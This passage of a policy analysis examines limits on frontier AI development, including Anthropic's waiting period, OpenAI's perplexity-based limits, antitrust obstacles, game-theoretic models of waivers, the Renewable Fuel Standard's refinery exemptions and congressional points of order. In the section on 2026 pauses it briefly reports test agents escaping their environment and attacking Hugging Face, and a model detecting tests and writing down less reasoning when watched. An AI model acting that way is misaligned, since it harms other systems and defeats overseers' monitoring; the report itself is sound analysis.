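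However, a developer can keep its more demanding promises in a separate document. OpenAI has published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices align with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. It depends on the laws' compute thresholds, unlike the Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Anthropic has also written a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, in addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy. The AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz concludes on his blog, thezvi, that Anthropic will submit one document for the law and another "for real" if it has to. OpenAI gives a more innocent explanation, saying that its definitions of catastrophic risk may differ from the legal ones. Whatever the motive, a developer that drops a promise from its voluntary document probably doesn't have to justify the change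 to California.

### Anthropic's 14 days and six weeks

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety work could catch up. On November 30, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and measures that Anthropic was taking alone.

One limit Anthropic has set for itself is a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it "will not apply that model to research aimed at improving the capabilities" of later ones. The wait is meant to give researchers time to examine a model before it is used to help build its successor. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the promise in full and finds it hopelessly inadequate.

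The promise covers only work on capabilities, so safety research is exempt. This exemption is sensible because researchers need the new model to study it, but the boundary is hard to enforce. A method for finding errors in a model's reasoning, for example, can make the model both safer and more capable. Anthropic decides how to classify each project and whether a model advances the frontier. It calls the wait an experiment, and Amodei has said it may get longer. Anthropic could also end the wait without anyone's permission, though doing so would bring some bad publicity.

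Anthropic has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, a Reuters report, says that Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring during the delay and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The delay is a bigger sacrifice than the waiting period because the next model arrives later, although smaller research projects continue, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*. Amodei has promised to extend the delay if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress by January, but Anthropic again makes that judgment itself.

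The 14 days are far fewer than the 60 to 90 Amodei wants the law to require at first. Reuters attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic had gone public earlier in November, and its shares were up about 10% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, but shareholders didn't obviously object to these measures.

Häggström calculates that if the dangerous phase of self-improvement took six generations of models, six waits would give humanity 84 more days. He thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. That promise has no deadline and no test, and thezvi can't see how Amodei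 would find out in time that he was wrong.

### Limits based on perplexity

A limit that applied to every developer would remove the worry about falling behind competitors. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 22, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for basing common safety standards on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To measure perplexity, researchers take N tokens of text that the model did not see in training and note the probability pᵢ that it gave to each token that actually came next. Then:

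L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^L

L is the log-perplexity, also known as cross-entropy loss, and lower values are better. If a model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, L is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, as if the model were guessing among four equally likely tokens.

GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI saw what it calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics in models that scored below 0.8. Pachocki expects more new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to commit to not crossing an agreed limit until they can monitor AI behaviour better. One possible milestone for better monitoring is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring,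 in which overseers read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

Perplexity has one clear advantage over training compute as the basis for a cap: it usually falls when a better algorithm makes a model more capable. A developer could use such an algorithm to train a more capable model and stay under a compute cap, but the lower perplexity would count against a perplexity limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes an employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, who prefers perplexity for this reason.

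Perplexity fails to capture a great deal, though. Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists weaknesses that Pachocki concedes, including that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models much more capable without reducing their perplexity. Thezvi reads OpenAI's graph as showing that pre-training barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A limit set slightly below GPT-4's score would therefore have blocked the larger GPT-4.5 and little else in that time. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, suspects that the graph's shape is partly an artefact of measurement.

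Scores are also hard to compare between companies, as Microsoft's AI chief objected in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Suppose the logarithms for a document add up to a total loss of 1,000. The log-perplexity is 0.8 if the model's tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) produces 1,250 tokens, but 1.0 if another tokenizer produces 1,000 tokens with the same total loss. A developer could therefore stay within a limit by changing its tokenizer. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would solve this problem, but developers would still have to agree on a test text and keep it out of their training data.

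Pachocki proposed neither a first value nor a date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*, so there is no limit to suspend yet. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, developed the idea on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence exceeds human intelligence, and want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. They concede that interpreting such standards will take "some degree of judgment".

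OpenAI's proposal doesn't name anyone to decide when a limit should evolve. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the statement also identifies no verifier and no consequence for a developer that breaks the limit. If the developers made that decision themselves, they could waive the limit together whenever it became inconvenient to all of them. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" in a post quoted by NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI has already given something up for it by showing competitors its perplexity figures, but it could abandon the proposal tomorrow and lose only credibility.

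### The White House Accord and antitrust law

The industry already has one common agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed on September 29. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, it sets up four layers of oversight and relies on self-regulation, and Trump described it as "morally binding". Since nobody can enforce it in court, each signatory can release itself. Leaving might annoy the president, but he opposes broad restrictions on AI, so a company that left to move faster would have little to fear from him.

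Developers that wanted firmer limits could violate antitrust law by agreeing to them in a contract with one another. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that courts could see a pact to slow AI development as an agreement among competitors to restrict output. If a court finds that restricting output is the pact's only purpose, the pact is illegal per se, which means that the court will not consider its benefits. If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, the court applies the "rule of reason" and weighs the benefits to competition against the harms.

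A good motive may not help much under either test. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), which Holland & Knight cites, the Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Encouragement from the White House may not help either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), which the firm also cites, the Court held that tacit approval by officials gave the oil companies no immunity.

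Holland & Knight thinks courts would view companies more favorably if they jointly funded safety research while each set its own development schedule, but that arrangement would include no common limit. An existing statute on joint research gives only partial antitrust protection, so a binding pact would probably need help from Congress. Amodei has asked for "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions". Such a waiver would strengthen a limit on AI rather than weaken it, because developers could hold one another to their promises. Until they get one, the legally safe course is for each developer to make its promises independently, which leaves it free to withdraw them.

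### The pauses of 2026

Companies paused work more than once in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Holland & Knight, OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning and work on its Astra model, and slowed other development. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which Altman and Brockman said came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic delayed its next training run, postponed the general release of some advanced models that fell short of its standards, and restricted internal use of another. The training delay is all the more impressive because, by Amodei's account, it did not follow an incident.

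These decisions are evidence against the view that self-imposed limits are only for show. The companies lost time in an expensive race even though their own policies allowed them to continue. Amodei suggests how restraint can benefit a company. He writes that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that when they tell the companies they turned down, those companies take more interest in the practice. Fortune (2026) reports that over 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter on pacing AI development. A company that openly broke a promise to pause might lose some of these employees.

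But the signatories, Amodei among them, were asking the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing down, which suggests they didn't expect voluntary pauses to be enough. Fortune describes OpenAI and Anthropic as competing to look the most attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers leave. The pause in Astra's training lasted a few weeks. According to 80,000 Hours, safety testers then found that Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it.

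## When does a limit still bind if exceptions are cheap?

OpenAI and Anthropic paused work voluntarily in 2026, but a legal limit must also bind developers that would not do so. Whether it does depends largely on how much a developer gains by escaping the limit and how much it loses by trying.

### The developer's calculation

Call B the amount a developer would gain if a limit did not apply to it. The developer can comply and gain nothing. It can ask for a waiver, which costs w in fees and delay whatever the answer, and which the authority grants with probability q. Or it can break the rule and pay a sanction F with probability p. On average, it can expect:

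comply: 0

apply: qB − w

violate: B − pF

A developer therefore gains from applying for a waiver when qB is greater than w, and from violating the limit when B is greater than pF. The limit is certain to bind only when neither condition holds. If only the first holds, the limit still binds the share 1 − q of applicants that the authority turns down.

This highly simplified calculation assumes that the developer is risk-neutral, so it values a 10% chance of $500 million at $50 million. It also assumes that the developer keeps its gain after paying the sanction, complies if the authority refuses a waiver, and cares only about money.

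Suppose, for illustration, that B is $500 million and an application costs $5 million. Applying is then worthwhile whenever q is above 1%, so the authority would have to refuse more than 99 of every 100 such requests before developers stopped asking. The limit is weaker still if developers can reapply after each refusal. If each request has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that the limit still binds after five requests is only 59%. Rules on reapplying, such as the EU's six-month wait, therefore matter more than fees of this size.

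If the developer broke the rule and was sure to be fined $1 million, the most California can seek for one violation, it would still keep $499 million of its $500 million gain. A fine of $1.2 billion, the EU's 3% applied to an assumed turnover of $40 billion, deters only if p, the chance of paying it, is above about 42% (500 ÷ 1,200). A developer that saw a one-in-three chance of paying would expect to lose $400 million and gain $500 million, so it would go ahead. An authority's chance of catching a violation depends on what it can measure and whom it can question.

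The result changes if the authority can take the gain away, for example by making the developer withdraw the model before it earns anything. Violating the limit then pays only when (1 − p)B exceeds pF, so the $1.2 billion fine deters once p is above about 29%. A company that fears bankruptcy may obey at a lower p, while one that believes the first developer to reach some capability will win the whole market may still violate the limit at a higher one.

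Weak sanctions also reduce the demand for waivers. If violating the limit is profitable even after the expected fine, a waiver adds only protection from that fine, which is worth q × pF. When a $1 million fine is certain, this protection is worth at most $1 million. If the application costs $5 million, the developer skips it and breaks the rule. An authority that receives no requests therefore can't conclude that developers are content with the limit.

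A developer that can exempt itself pays no fee and waits for no answer, so w is close to zero and q is effectively 100%. Only the risk that an authority will later disagree can restrain the developer, and F may also be zero if the law forgives honest mistakes.

### What the gain means under a trigger and under a cap

Under a trigger, a developer is allowed to train the model anyway, so B is only the cost of the duties it avoids, such as tests, audits, staff time and possibly a delayed release. Under a cap, B is the whole profit from a model the developer could not otherwise build, including any lead over its rivals. The table uses the same application cost and fines for both, but sets B at an illustrative $10 million for a trigger and $500 million for a cap.

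| | Trigger: B = $10 million | Cap: B = $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| A $5 million application pays if q is above | 50% | 1% |
| Does a certain $1 million fine deter? | No | No |
| A $1.2 billion fine deters if p is above | 0.8% | 42% |

The largest fine is more than enough to enforce the reporting threshold, but it may not be enough to enforce the cap. If a legislature turned a reporting threshold into a prohibition but kept the same penalties and waiver procedure, the rule would be much weaker because developers would have fifty times as much incentive to escape it.

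Lawmakers could compensate by making applications more expensive, and delay can cost a developer far more than fees. If a developer left 16,000 chips idle for 90 days while waiting for an answer, it would lose about $69 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. Together with the $5 million fee, this loss would raise the break-even q for the cap from 1% to about 15%. But a developer that planned ahead could use the chips for permitted work while it waited and lose very little.

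### Why one waiver leads to another

So far B has been fixed, but in a race it depends on whether rivals are exempt too. The table shows payoffs, in arbitrary units, for two developers under the same limit. Each cell lists developer 1's payoff first, then developer 2's.

| | Developer 2 bound | Developer 2 exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Developer 1 bound | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| Developer 1 exempt | 14, 4 | 7, 7 |

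An exemption raises developer 1's payoff from 10 to 14 if the limit binds developer 2, and from 4 to 7 if developer 2 is exempt. The same is true for developer 2, so if exemptions are free, both take one. Each then gets 7 instead of the 10 they would get if the limit bound both, because both spend more on racing and neither gets ahead. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players' separate best choices leave both worse off.

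The two developers may still hold back if they expect to face each other for many years. Suppose each knows that if it takes an exemption, the other will follow a year later and stay exempt. Let δ be the weight a developer gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Holding back pays when

10/(1 − δ) ≥ 14 + 7δ/(1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 4/7, or about 0.57. A developer that expects the race to be over within a couple of years may give the later years less weight than that, and then it has no reason to wait.

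A single waiver can upset this restraint, even if the authority had a good reason to grant it. Suppose an application costs 1 unit, a waiver is worth 4 units when everyone else is bound, and the authority normally grants one application in five. Applying is then worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 on average, which is less than it costs, so an ordinary developer doesn't apply. Now suppose a rival with an unusually harmless model gets a waiver. A second waiver is worth only 3 units, but the developer can now argue that the authority should treat competitors alike. If this raises its chance of success to one in two, applying is worth 1.5 on average, so it applies, even though it would have been content to stay bound if nobody had a waiver.

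A developer can therefore sincerely support a strict limit and still ask for an exemption from it. Both developers would gain from a rule that denied waivers to everyone, because each would get a payoff of 10 instead of 7. These payoffs leave out the public, which bears much of the risk if the models are dangerous.

### Exceptions for harmless models

The simplest argument for exceptions is that compute thresholds catch models that aren't dangerous. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, written for a California working group on frontier AI policy, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) suggest exempting a model if it has not materially contributed to a particular risk after months of deployment, or if it has fallen out of use. They say the exemption could rest on the developer's own statement, a third party's certificate or a regulator's approval.

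This works well for triggers because the model already exists, months of use provide evidence about it, and the authority can usually reinstate the duties if it makes a mistake. Under a cap, the developer needs the exemption before it trains the model, so there is no record of use to examine. If the exemption were based on the developer's own statement, q would be 100% and no one would distinguish harmless models from dangerous ones.

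Even good reviewers make some mistakes. Suppose they approve 90% of harmless models and 10% of dangerous ones. If a dangerous model is worth $500 million to its developer, a 10% chance of approval is worth $50 million, ten times the $5 million cost of applying. If two such developers apply, the chance that at least one is approved is 19%. That rate may be acceptable when a waiver only removes a reporting duty, but it is high for a rule meant to prevent catastrophes.

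A deposit that applicants lose if the authority refuses would discourage weak applications more than strong ones. With a deposit of just over $50 million, the developer of the dangerous model no longer gains by applying, because it expects to gain $50 million but lose $5 million in costs and a little over $45 million of its deposit. The developer of an equally valuable harmless model expects to lose only about $5 million of its deposit. However, the deposit works only if developers know better than chance which kind of model they have, and it also discourages applications for harmless models of low value. A university whose harmless model was worth $10 million to it would no longer apply.

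### Escape clauses in trade agreements

A different argument, from research on trade agreements, is that exceptions make a rule last longer. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) studies escape clauses, which let a country temporarily suspend a trade concession without breaking the agreement. It models trade policy as a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which each government faces unpredictable domestic pressure to protect its industries. A government under severe pressure would otherwise break the agreement, and the retaliation may destroy it. An escape clause lets the government accept a penalty, protect the industry for a time and then return to the rules with its reputation intact.

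An escape clause must carry a penalty for using it. If the penalty is too low, governments use the clause all the time and the agreement achieves little. If it is too high, they break the agreement instead. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, a country that used the main escape clause had to negotiate compensation for the exporters it harmed or accept equivalent retaliation.

The developer's calculation gives the same result. Suppose a developer would gain $100 million by escaping a limit in an ordinary year and $800 million in an exceptional one, and that the expected sanction for a violation, pF, is $600 million. If there is no escape clause, it complies in ordinary years and violates in the exceptional one. Now let it escape lawfully for a fixed price:

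| Price of escaping | Ordinary year | Exceptional year |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | Escapes | Escapes |
| $300 million | Complies | Escapes and pays |
| $700 million | Complies | Violates |

Any price between $100 million and $600 million keeps the developer within the law and makes it pay for the exception. The upper limit is the expected sanction, pF, so an escape clause can't make up for weak enforcement. If pF were only $80 million, no price would work, because any price the developer would pay rather than break the law would also be low enough for it to pay every year.

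Compensation would also change the game between the two developers. When one gets a waiver, it gains 4 units and its rival loses 6. If it had to compensate the rival for that loss, it would end up with 8 units, less than the 10 it had when the limit bound both, so it would apply only if its gain was unusually large. Waivers without compensation leave rivals with the loss, which is one reason they then ask for waivers of their own.

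Rosendorff and Milner also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach, because governments don't have to accept terms that might become intolerable later. Similarly, a legislature might pass a compute cap with a narrow and expensive exception but reject an absolute one.

But their argument depends on pressure that comes and goes. Competition between frontier developers is constant, so each developer could claim every year that its circumstances were exceptional. A country can also restore free trade by lowering a tariff, whereas a developer that trains a model during an exception keeps the model afterward. In this respect a cap on AI training resembles arms control more than trade, and Rosendorff and Milner note that some arms control agreements, such as the SALT agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, had no such escape clauses.

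Governments choose the easiest way out of a trade commitment. Trade law also allows duties against unfairly priced or subsidised imports, and some economists cited by Rosendorff and Milner call these a "poor man's" escape clause, because a government can use them to protect an industry without paying compensation. Frontier AI laws have the same weakness, because developers would not use a carefully priced waiver if they could avoid the rule by having too little revenue or by calling a model a research prototype.

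### Broad waiver powers

*In Defense of Big Waiver* (2013), by the legal scholars David Barron and Todd Rakoff, defends broad waiver powers. Such powers are attractive for AI policy because an agency could exempt models from the rule when they no longer need supervision, without waiting for a new law.

A broad power lets whoever holds office determine q. This does little harm if officials resist pressure and can correct their mistakes. Otherwise, developers have a reason to spend money persuading them, and the same statute can be strict under one administration and lax under the next. This has a long history in American fuel policy.

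### The record of the Renewable Fuel Standard

The Renewable Fuel Standard requires refiners and importers to blend a minimum volume of renewable fuel, such as corn ethanol, into American transport fuel. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) converts this volume into a percentage of each company's gasoline and diesel sales. Companies prove compliance with tradable credits called RINs, each representing the equivalent of a gallon of ethanol.

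A refinery that processes no more than 75,000 barrels of crude oil a day can ask EPA to release it from a year's renewable fuel obligation because of "disproportionate economic hardship". The law calls this a small refinery exemption, but it works as a waiver because EPA decides each case. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS)*, the statute doesn't define hardship and sets no deadline for applying, although EPA must answer within 90 days. The size limit applies to the refinery, not its owner. EPA's *August 31, 2026 Decisions on Petitions for RFS Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026) acknowledges that large multinational companies own many of these refineries, and BIC Magazine's *EPA grants 1.76 billion biofuel exemptions, weighs shifting obligations to larger refiners* (2026) reported that plants belonging to Marathon Petroleum and Chevron were among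 the latest to benefit.

In some of its early decisions, EPA found hardship only if a refinery both bore disproportionate costs and faced a threat to its viability. For 2016, Congress told the Department of Energy, which advises EPA on these petitions, to recommend a half exemption if a refinery met either test. EPA went further and granted a full exemption whenever the Department recommended half. EPA published these totals for exempted gasoline and diesel, as they stood in June 2021:

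| Compliance year | Gasoline and diesel exempted (billion gallons) |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 1.98 |
| 2014 | 2.30 |
| 2015 | 3.07 |
| 2016 | 7.84 |
| 2017 | 17.05 |
| 2018 | 13.42 |

The exempted volume rose more than fivefold between 2015 and 2017, although Congress had not changed the statutory test. The instruction for 2016 appeared only in a statement accompanying a spending law.

Under the next administration, EPA concluded that refineries pass the cost of credits on to their customers and so suffer no hardship from the standard. It denied 105 petitions in 2022 and 26 more in 2023. After courts rejected that reasoning, the agency changed course again. It decided 175 petitions at once in August 2025 and another 16 that November. In August 2026 it decided six more, then the 34 petitions for 2025 at the end of the month. The table combines these four rounds but leaves out 12 petitions for 2016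 to 2018, three of which the agency half granted. It may not include every decision for each year.

| Compliance year | Petitions | Full exemptions | Half exemptions | Denied or ineligible | Credits exempted (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29 | 25 | 4 | 0 | 1,460 |
| 2020 | 30 | 7 | 17 | 6 | 770 |
| 2021 | 28 | 15 | 10 | 3 | 1,060 |
| 2022 | 26 | 6 | 16 | 4 | 830 |
| 2023 | 34 | 7 | 19 | 8 | 930 |
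| 2024 | 38 | 6 | 22 | 10 | 1,130 |
| 2025 | 34 | 18 | 11 | 5 | 1,760 |

EPA granted full or half relief on 183 of these 219 petitions, or about 84%. Two or three years earlier, it was denying such petitions in bulk under the same statutory clause.

Exemptions are valuable enough to explain why refineries keep asking for them. The 1.76 billion credits for 2025 went to 29 refineries, an average of about 61 million each. BIC Magazine reports that an ethanol credit sold for $1.78 just before the announcement. At that price, the average exemption would be worth about $108 million, though this is a rough figure because prices vary over time and by type of credit. A petition requires little more than financial records and an account of the refinery's hardship. If preparing one cost $1 million, applying would pay at any q above 1%.

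### What the courts did

Courts have struck down both EPA's grants and its denials of hardship exemptions. In 2020 the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit vacated three exemptions, partly because EPA had counted hardship that the fuel standard did not cause. It also held that a refinery could extend an exemption only if it had held one every year, but the Supreme Court reversed that part in *HollyFrontier v. Renewable Fuels Association* (2021). In 2024 the D.C. Circuit vacated EPA's 2022 denials. It held that the fuel standard need not be the only cause of a refinery's hardship, and that EPA's evidence didn't show that these refineries recovered all their costs. Because "hardship" is so vague, lawyers could challenge EPA whether it granted or denied an exemption.

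Biofuel producers, who lose sales when EPA exempts a refinery, found it harder to get courts to hear their challenges. When one of their groups sued over EPA's looser criteria, the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case because it attacked a general pattern instead of a particular decision. As the Congressional Research Service explains, the number of petitions filed and granted wasn't public when the group sued, and EPA treated petitioners' names and its decisions as confidential. The agency now releases some information about each petition filed since July 2022, according to EPA's *RFS Small Refinery Exemptions*. The Renewable Fuels Association challenged both rounds of exemption decisions from August 2026 in court within a few weeks, as AgWired's *RFA Files Challenge to Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026) reported. Publishing decisions gives people who oppose a waiver something specific to challenge.

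### Making others carry the exempted volume

EPA has tried to protect the total volume of renewable fuel by shifting exempted obligations to other companies. Suppose the law requires 20 billion gallons of renewable fuel and companies sell 180 billion gallons of gasoline and diesel. Each company's obligation is 20 ÷ 180, or 11.1% of its sales. If EPA later exempts refineries that sell 9 billion gallons, the country uses 1 billion gallons less renewable fuel than the law requires. If EPA accounts for these exemptions in advance, it divides 20 by 171 instead, and everyone else's obligation rises to 11.7%.

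Until 2020 the agency made no such allowance for exemptions it granted after setting the percentage, so the 13.4 billion gallons exempted for 2018 reduced the total. Since then it has tried to predict exemptions, but its predictions can be badly wrong. According to Oklahoma Farm Report's *EPA Announces Action on 2025 Small Refinery Exemptions and Related Actions* (2026), EPA used a three-year average to predict that it would exempt 990 million credits for 2025, but it exempted 1,760 million because more refineries applied and their finances had changed.

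Late exemptions also weaken demand for new fuel in later years. When EPA exempts a refinery from a past year's obligation, the credits the refinery would have used return to the market, and companies can carry some of them forward instead of buying new fuel. After the first large round of exemptions, EPA warned in a 2025 proposal, *Renewable Fuel Standard (RFS) Program*, that the 1.4 billion credits freed for 2023 and 2024 could reduce fuel production in 2026 and 2027.

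In March 2026 EPA therefore raised the requirements for 2026 and 2027 by 70% of the volumes it had exempted, or expected to exempt, for 2023 to 2025. DieselNet's *US EPA finalizes renewable fuels volumes for 2026-2027* (2026) puts the additions at 0.99 billion credits for 2026 and 1.04 billion for 2027. EPA had said it would not revisit the figure once it knew the actual exemptions, but it changed its mind after the August decisions, according to Mondaq's *EPA Issues Decisions On Small Refinery Exemptions* (2026). In October it proposed full reallocation, with comments due by December 4 (BIC Magazine, *EPA proposes full reallocation of refinery biofuel exemptions*, 2026). AFPM, a refiners' trade group, had already called the earlier reallocation plan unlawful in *The American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers' Comments on the Renewable Fuel Standard* (2025).

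Reallocation protects the total but makes exemptions more attractive. If refineries selling 54 of the 180 billion gallons in the example were exempt, the requirement for the others would rise to 15.9%. Each remaining company would then gain over 40% more from an exemption than when everyone shared the obligation, and would have a stronger claim to hardship. The rivalry game has a similar problem, but under reallocation each exemption raises the value of the next one.

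### Where the comparison with compute fails

If one refinery doesn't blend a gallon of ethanol, other companies can blend it instead. Shifting the obligation this way doesn't work for safety tests, because if a developer gets a waiver and releases a dangerous model, stricter testing of its rivals' models won't make that model safer. It could work only for a limit on the industry's total compute, where the authority could subtract one company's extra allowance from the others' shares. Even then, it wouldn't reduce the danger from a particular model.

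Mistakes are also easier to correct in fuel policy than in AI policy. EPA can add missing gallons to a later year's requirement, but nobody can recall a model's weights once others have copied them. A waiver rate far below the 84% that has cost biofuel producers money could therefore defeat a cap on dangerous models.

There are dozens of small refineries but only a handful of frontier developers, so a few waivers could free a large part of the AI industry, although the public could follow each decision more easily. A refinery argues that the rule hurts its finances, while a provider seeking release under the EU's AI Act must argue that its model poses no systemic risk. Competition makes the first argument more convincing but is irrelevant to the second, so an AI law should not allow waivers for economic hardship.

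Corn farmers and ethanol producers lose money from each exemption to the fuel standard, and they have the lawyers and votes to fight it. EPA promised to reallocate the 2025 exemptions shortly before congressional elections in which both farmers and refiners had a stake. A compute threshold would probably lack such defenders. An AI waiver would spread its risk across the whole public, and few people would know they had lost anything. The companies with the most immediate reason to object would be the developer's rivals, which might prefer to ask for their own waivers.

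## What does a point of order do to a waiver?

A legislature that sets a compute threshold can try to stop its successors from weakening it. In the US Congress, one way is through a point of order, a member's objection that a measure breaks the chamber's rules. The objection blocks the measure if the chair sustains it and the chamber doesn't waive the rule. Congress has enforced its budget limits this way since the Congressional Budget Act of 1974. Points of order have worked much better in the Senate than in the House, and they give no protection once supporters of an exemption have the votes to change the law.

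### From objection to ruling

Budget points of order usually begin with the words "it shall not be in order", followed by the kind of measure that the House or Senate may not consider. Saturno and Lynch (2024), in *Points of Order in the Congressional Budget Process*, stress that these rules are not self-enforcing. A member has to object on the floor before the presiding officer can rule. If nobody objects, the chamber can pass a measure that breaks the rule.

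In the Senate, the presiding officer rules on a point of order with advice from the parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who studies the chamber's precedents. A senator may move to waive the rule before or after someone raises the point of order, but not after the presiding officer has ruled, according to Budget Counsel, a reference guide to budget law. If the presiding officer sustains the point of order, the whole measure usually goes back to committee. Some points of order are "surgical" and remove only the offending provision, according to the Senate Budget Committee's *Budget Points of Order*.

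Waiving most points of order under the Budget Act requires three-fifths of all senators, or 60 if no seat is vacant, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. The Senate Budget Committee's *Roll Call Vote* (2026) notice for June 5 records that a motion to waive the act for one amendment failed with 54 votes for and 45 against. Another notice from the committee records a motion that failed in April, 50 to 48.

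Senators can waive a section of the act by a simple majority unless the act lists that section as needing 60 votes. Some of these listings are temporary. One group expired on September 30, 2002, and the Senate didn't renew it until October 16. Each later renewal that Saturno and Lynch list has also had an end date.

In the House, the majority can block a point of order before anyone raises it. The Rules Committee, which the majority party controls, writes special rules that set the terms of debate for particular bills. A special rule can waive one or all points of order, and the House adopts it by a simple majority. In 2009 testimony, Robert Dove, a former Senate parliamentarian, described a disagreement over whether the House should require a supermajority instead. Opponents said this would obstruct the will of the majority.

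The House also adopts its rules anew every two years. Between 2007 and 2024, Democratic majorities adopted a rule against increasing the deficit. Republican majorities replaced it with a rule against increasing mandatory spending, which doesn't restrict tax cuts. A compute clause only in the House rules could disappear when the majority next changes. A clause in a statute would survive, but a special rule could still waive it.

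### The record of the Byrd rule

The best evidence that a point of order can hold comes from the Byrd rule, which governs a Senate procedure called reconciliation. Most bills need 60 votes to end debate. Reconciliation bills, which change taxes and spending, need only a simple majority because debate on them is limited to 20 hours. By 1985 senators were filling these bills with unrelated provisions, and Senator Robert Byrd counted 122 in one bill. The Senate adopted his rule 96 to 0.

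Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision that is "extraneous" under one of six tests. A provision is extraneous if, for example, it doesn't change spending or revenue, or if the change is "merely incidental" to its other effects. A successful objection removes only that provision from the bill, and waiving the rule takes 60 votes.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* (2022), senators had raised 83 points of order under the rule since 1985, and 73 had succeeded at least in part. Senators had also voted on 69 motions to waive the rule and rejected 60, so only 13% succeeded, whereas EPA granted full or half relief on 84% of the recent refinery petitions. The comparison is rough, because a senator may propose a waiver that is sure to fail just to put colleagues on record, but winning 60 votes in public is plainly harder than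 persuading one agency.

The rule also changes bills before they reach the floor. Senate staff go through a draft with the parliamentarian in a process called the "Byrd bath", and sponsors often rewrite or drop the provisions she advises against. Rewriting can preserve most of what a sponsor wants. In 2015 the House passed a repeal of the requirement that Americans have health insurance. The parliamentarian advised that the repeal's budgetary effects, though large, were merely incidental to a huge change in policy. Senators then kept the requirement but cut the penalty for breaking it to zero, which she advised was acceptable. The Congressional Research Service notes that some people considered the two versions equivalent as policy.

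The same tactic would work against a compute threshold. If a point of order prohibited only exemptions, a bill could keep every developer subject to the law but reduce the fine to zero.

### The weaker rule on unfunded mandates

The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 (UMRA) was meant to discourage Congress from imposing costs on state and local governments without paying for them. A member can object to a bill if its unfunded mandates are estimated to cost those governments more than a set limit, which was $85 million a year in 2021. For mandates on private companies, members can object only if the committee hasn't published a cost estimate.

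In the House, members rather than the chair decide this objection, by a simple majority vote on whether to consider the bill anyway. UMRA improves on the Budget Act in one way, by letting a member also object to a special rule that would waive the objection. But the House decides that by majority vote too, so a majority that wants the bill can override both objections.

The Congressional Research Service's *Unfunded Mandates Reform Act* (2021) counts 63 of these objections in the House from 1996 to 2020, of which one succeeded. Members often raised them to get the ten minutes of debate that came with each objection, which they could use to complain about earmarks or the pace of business.

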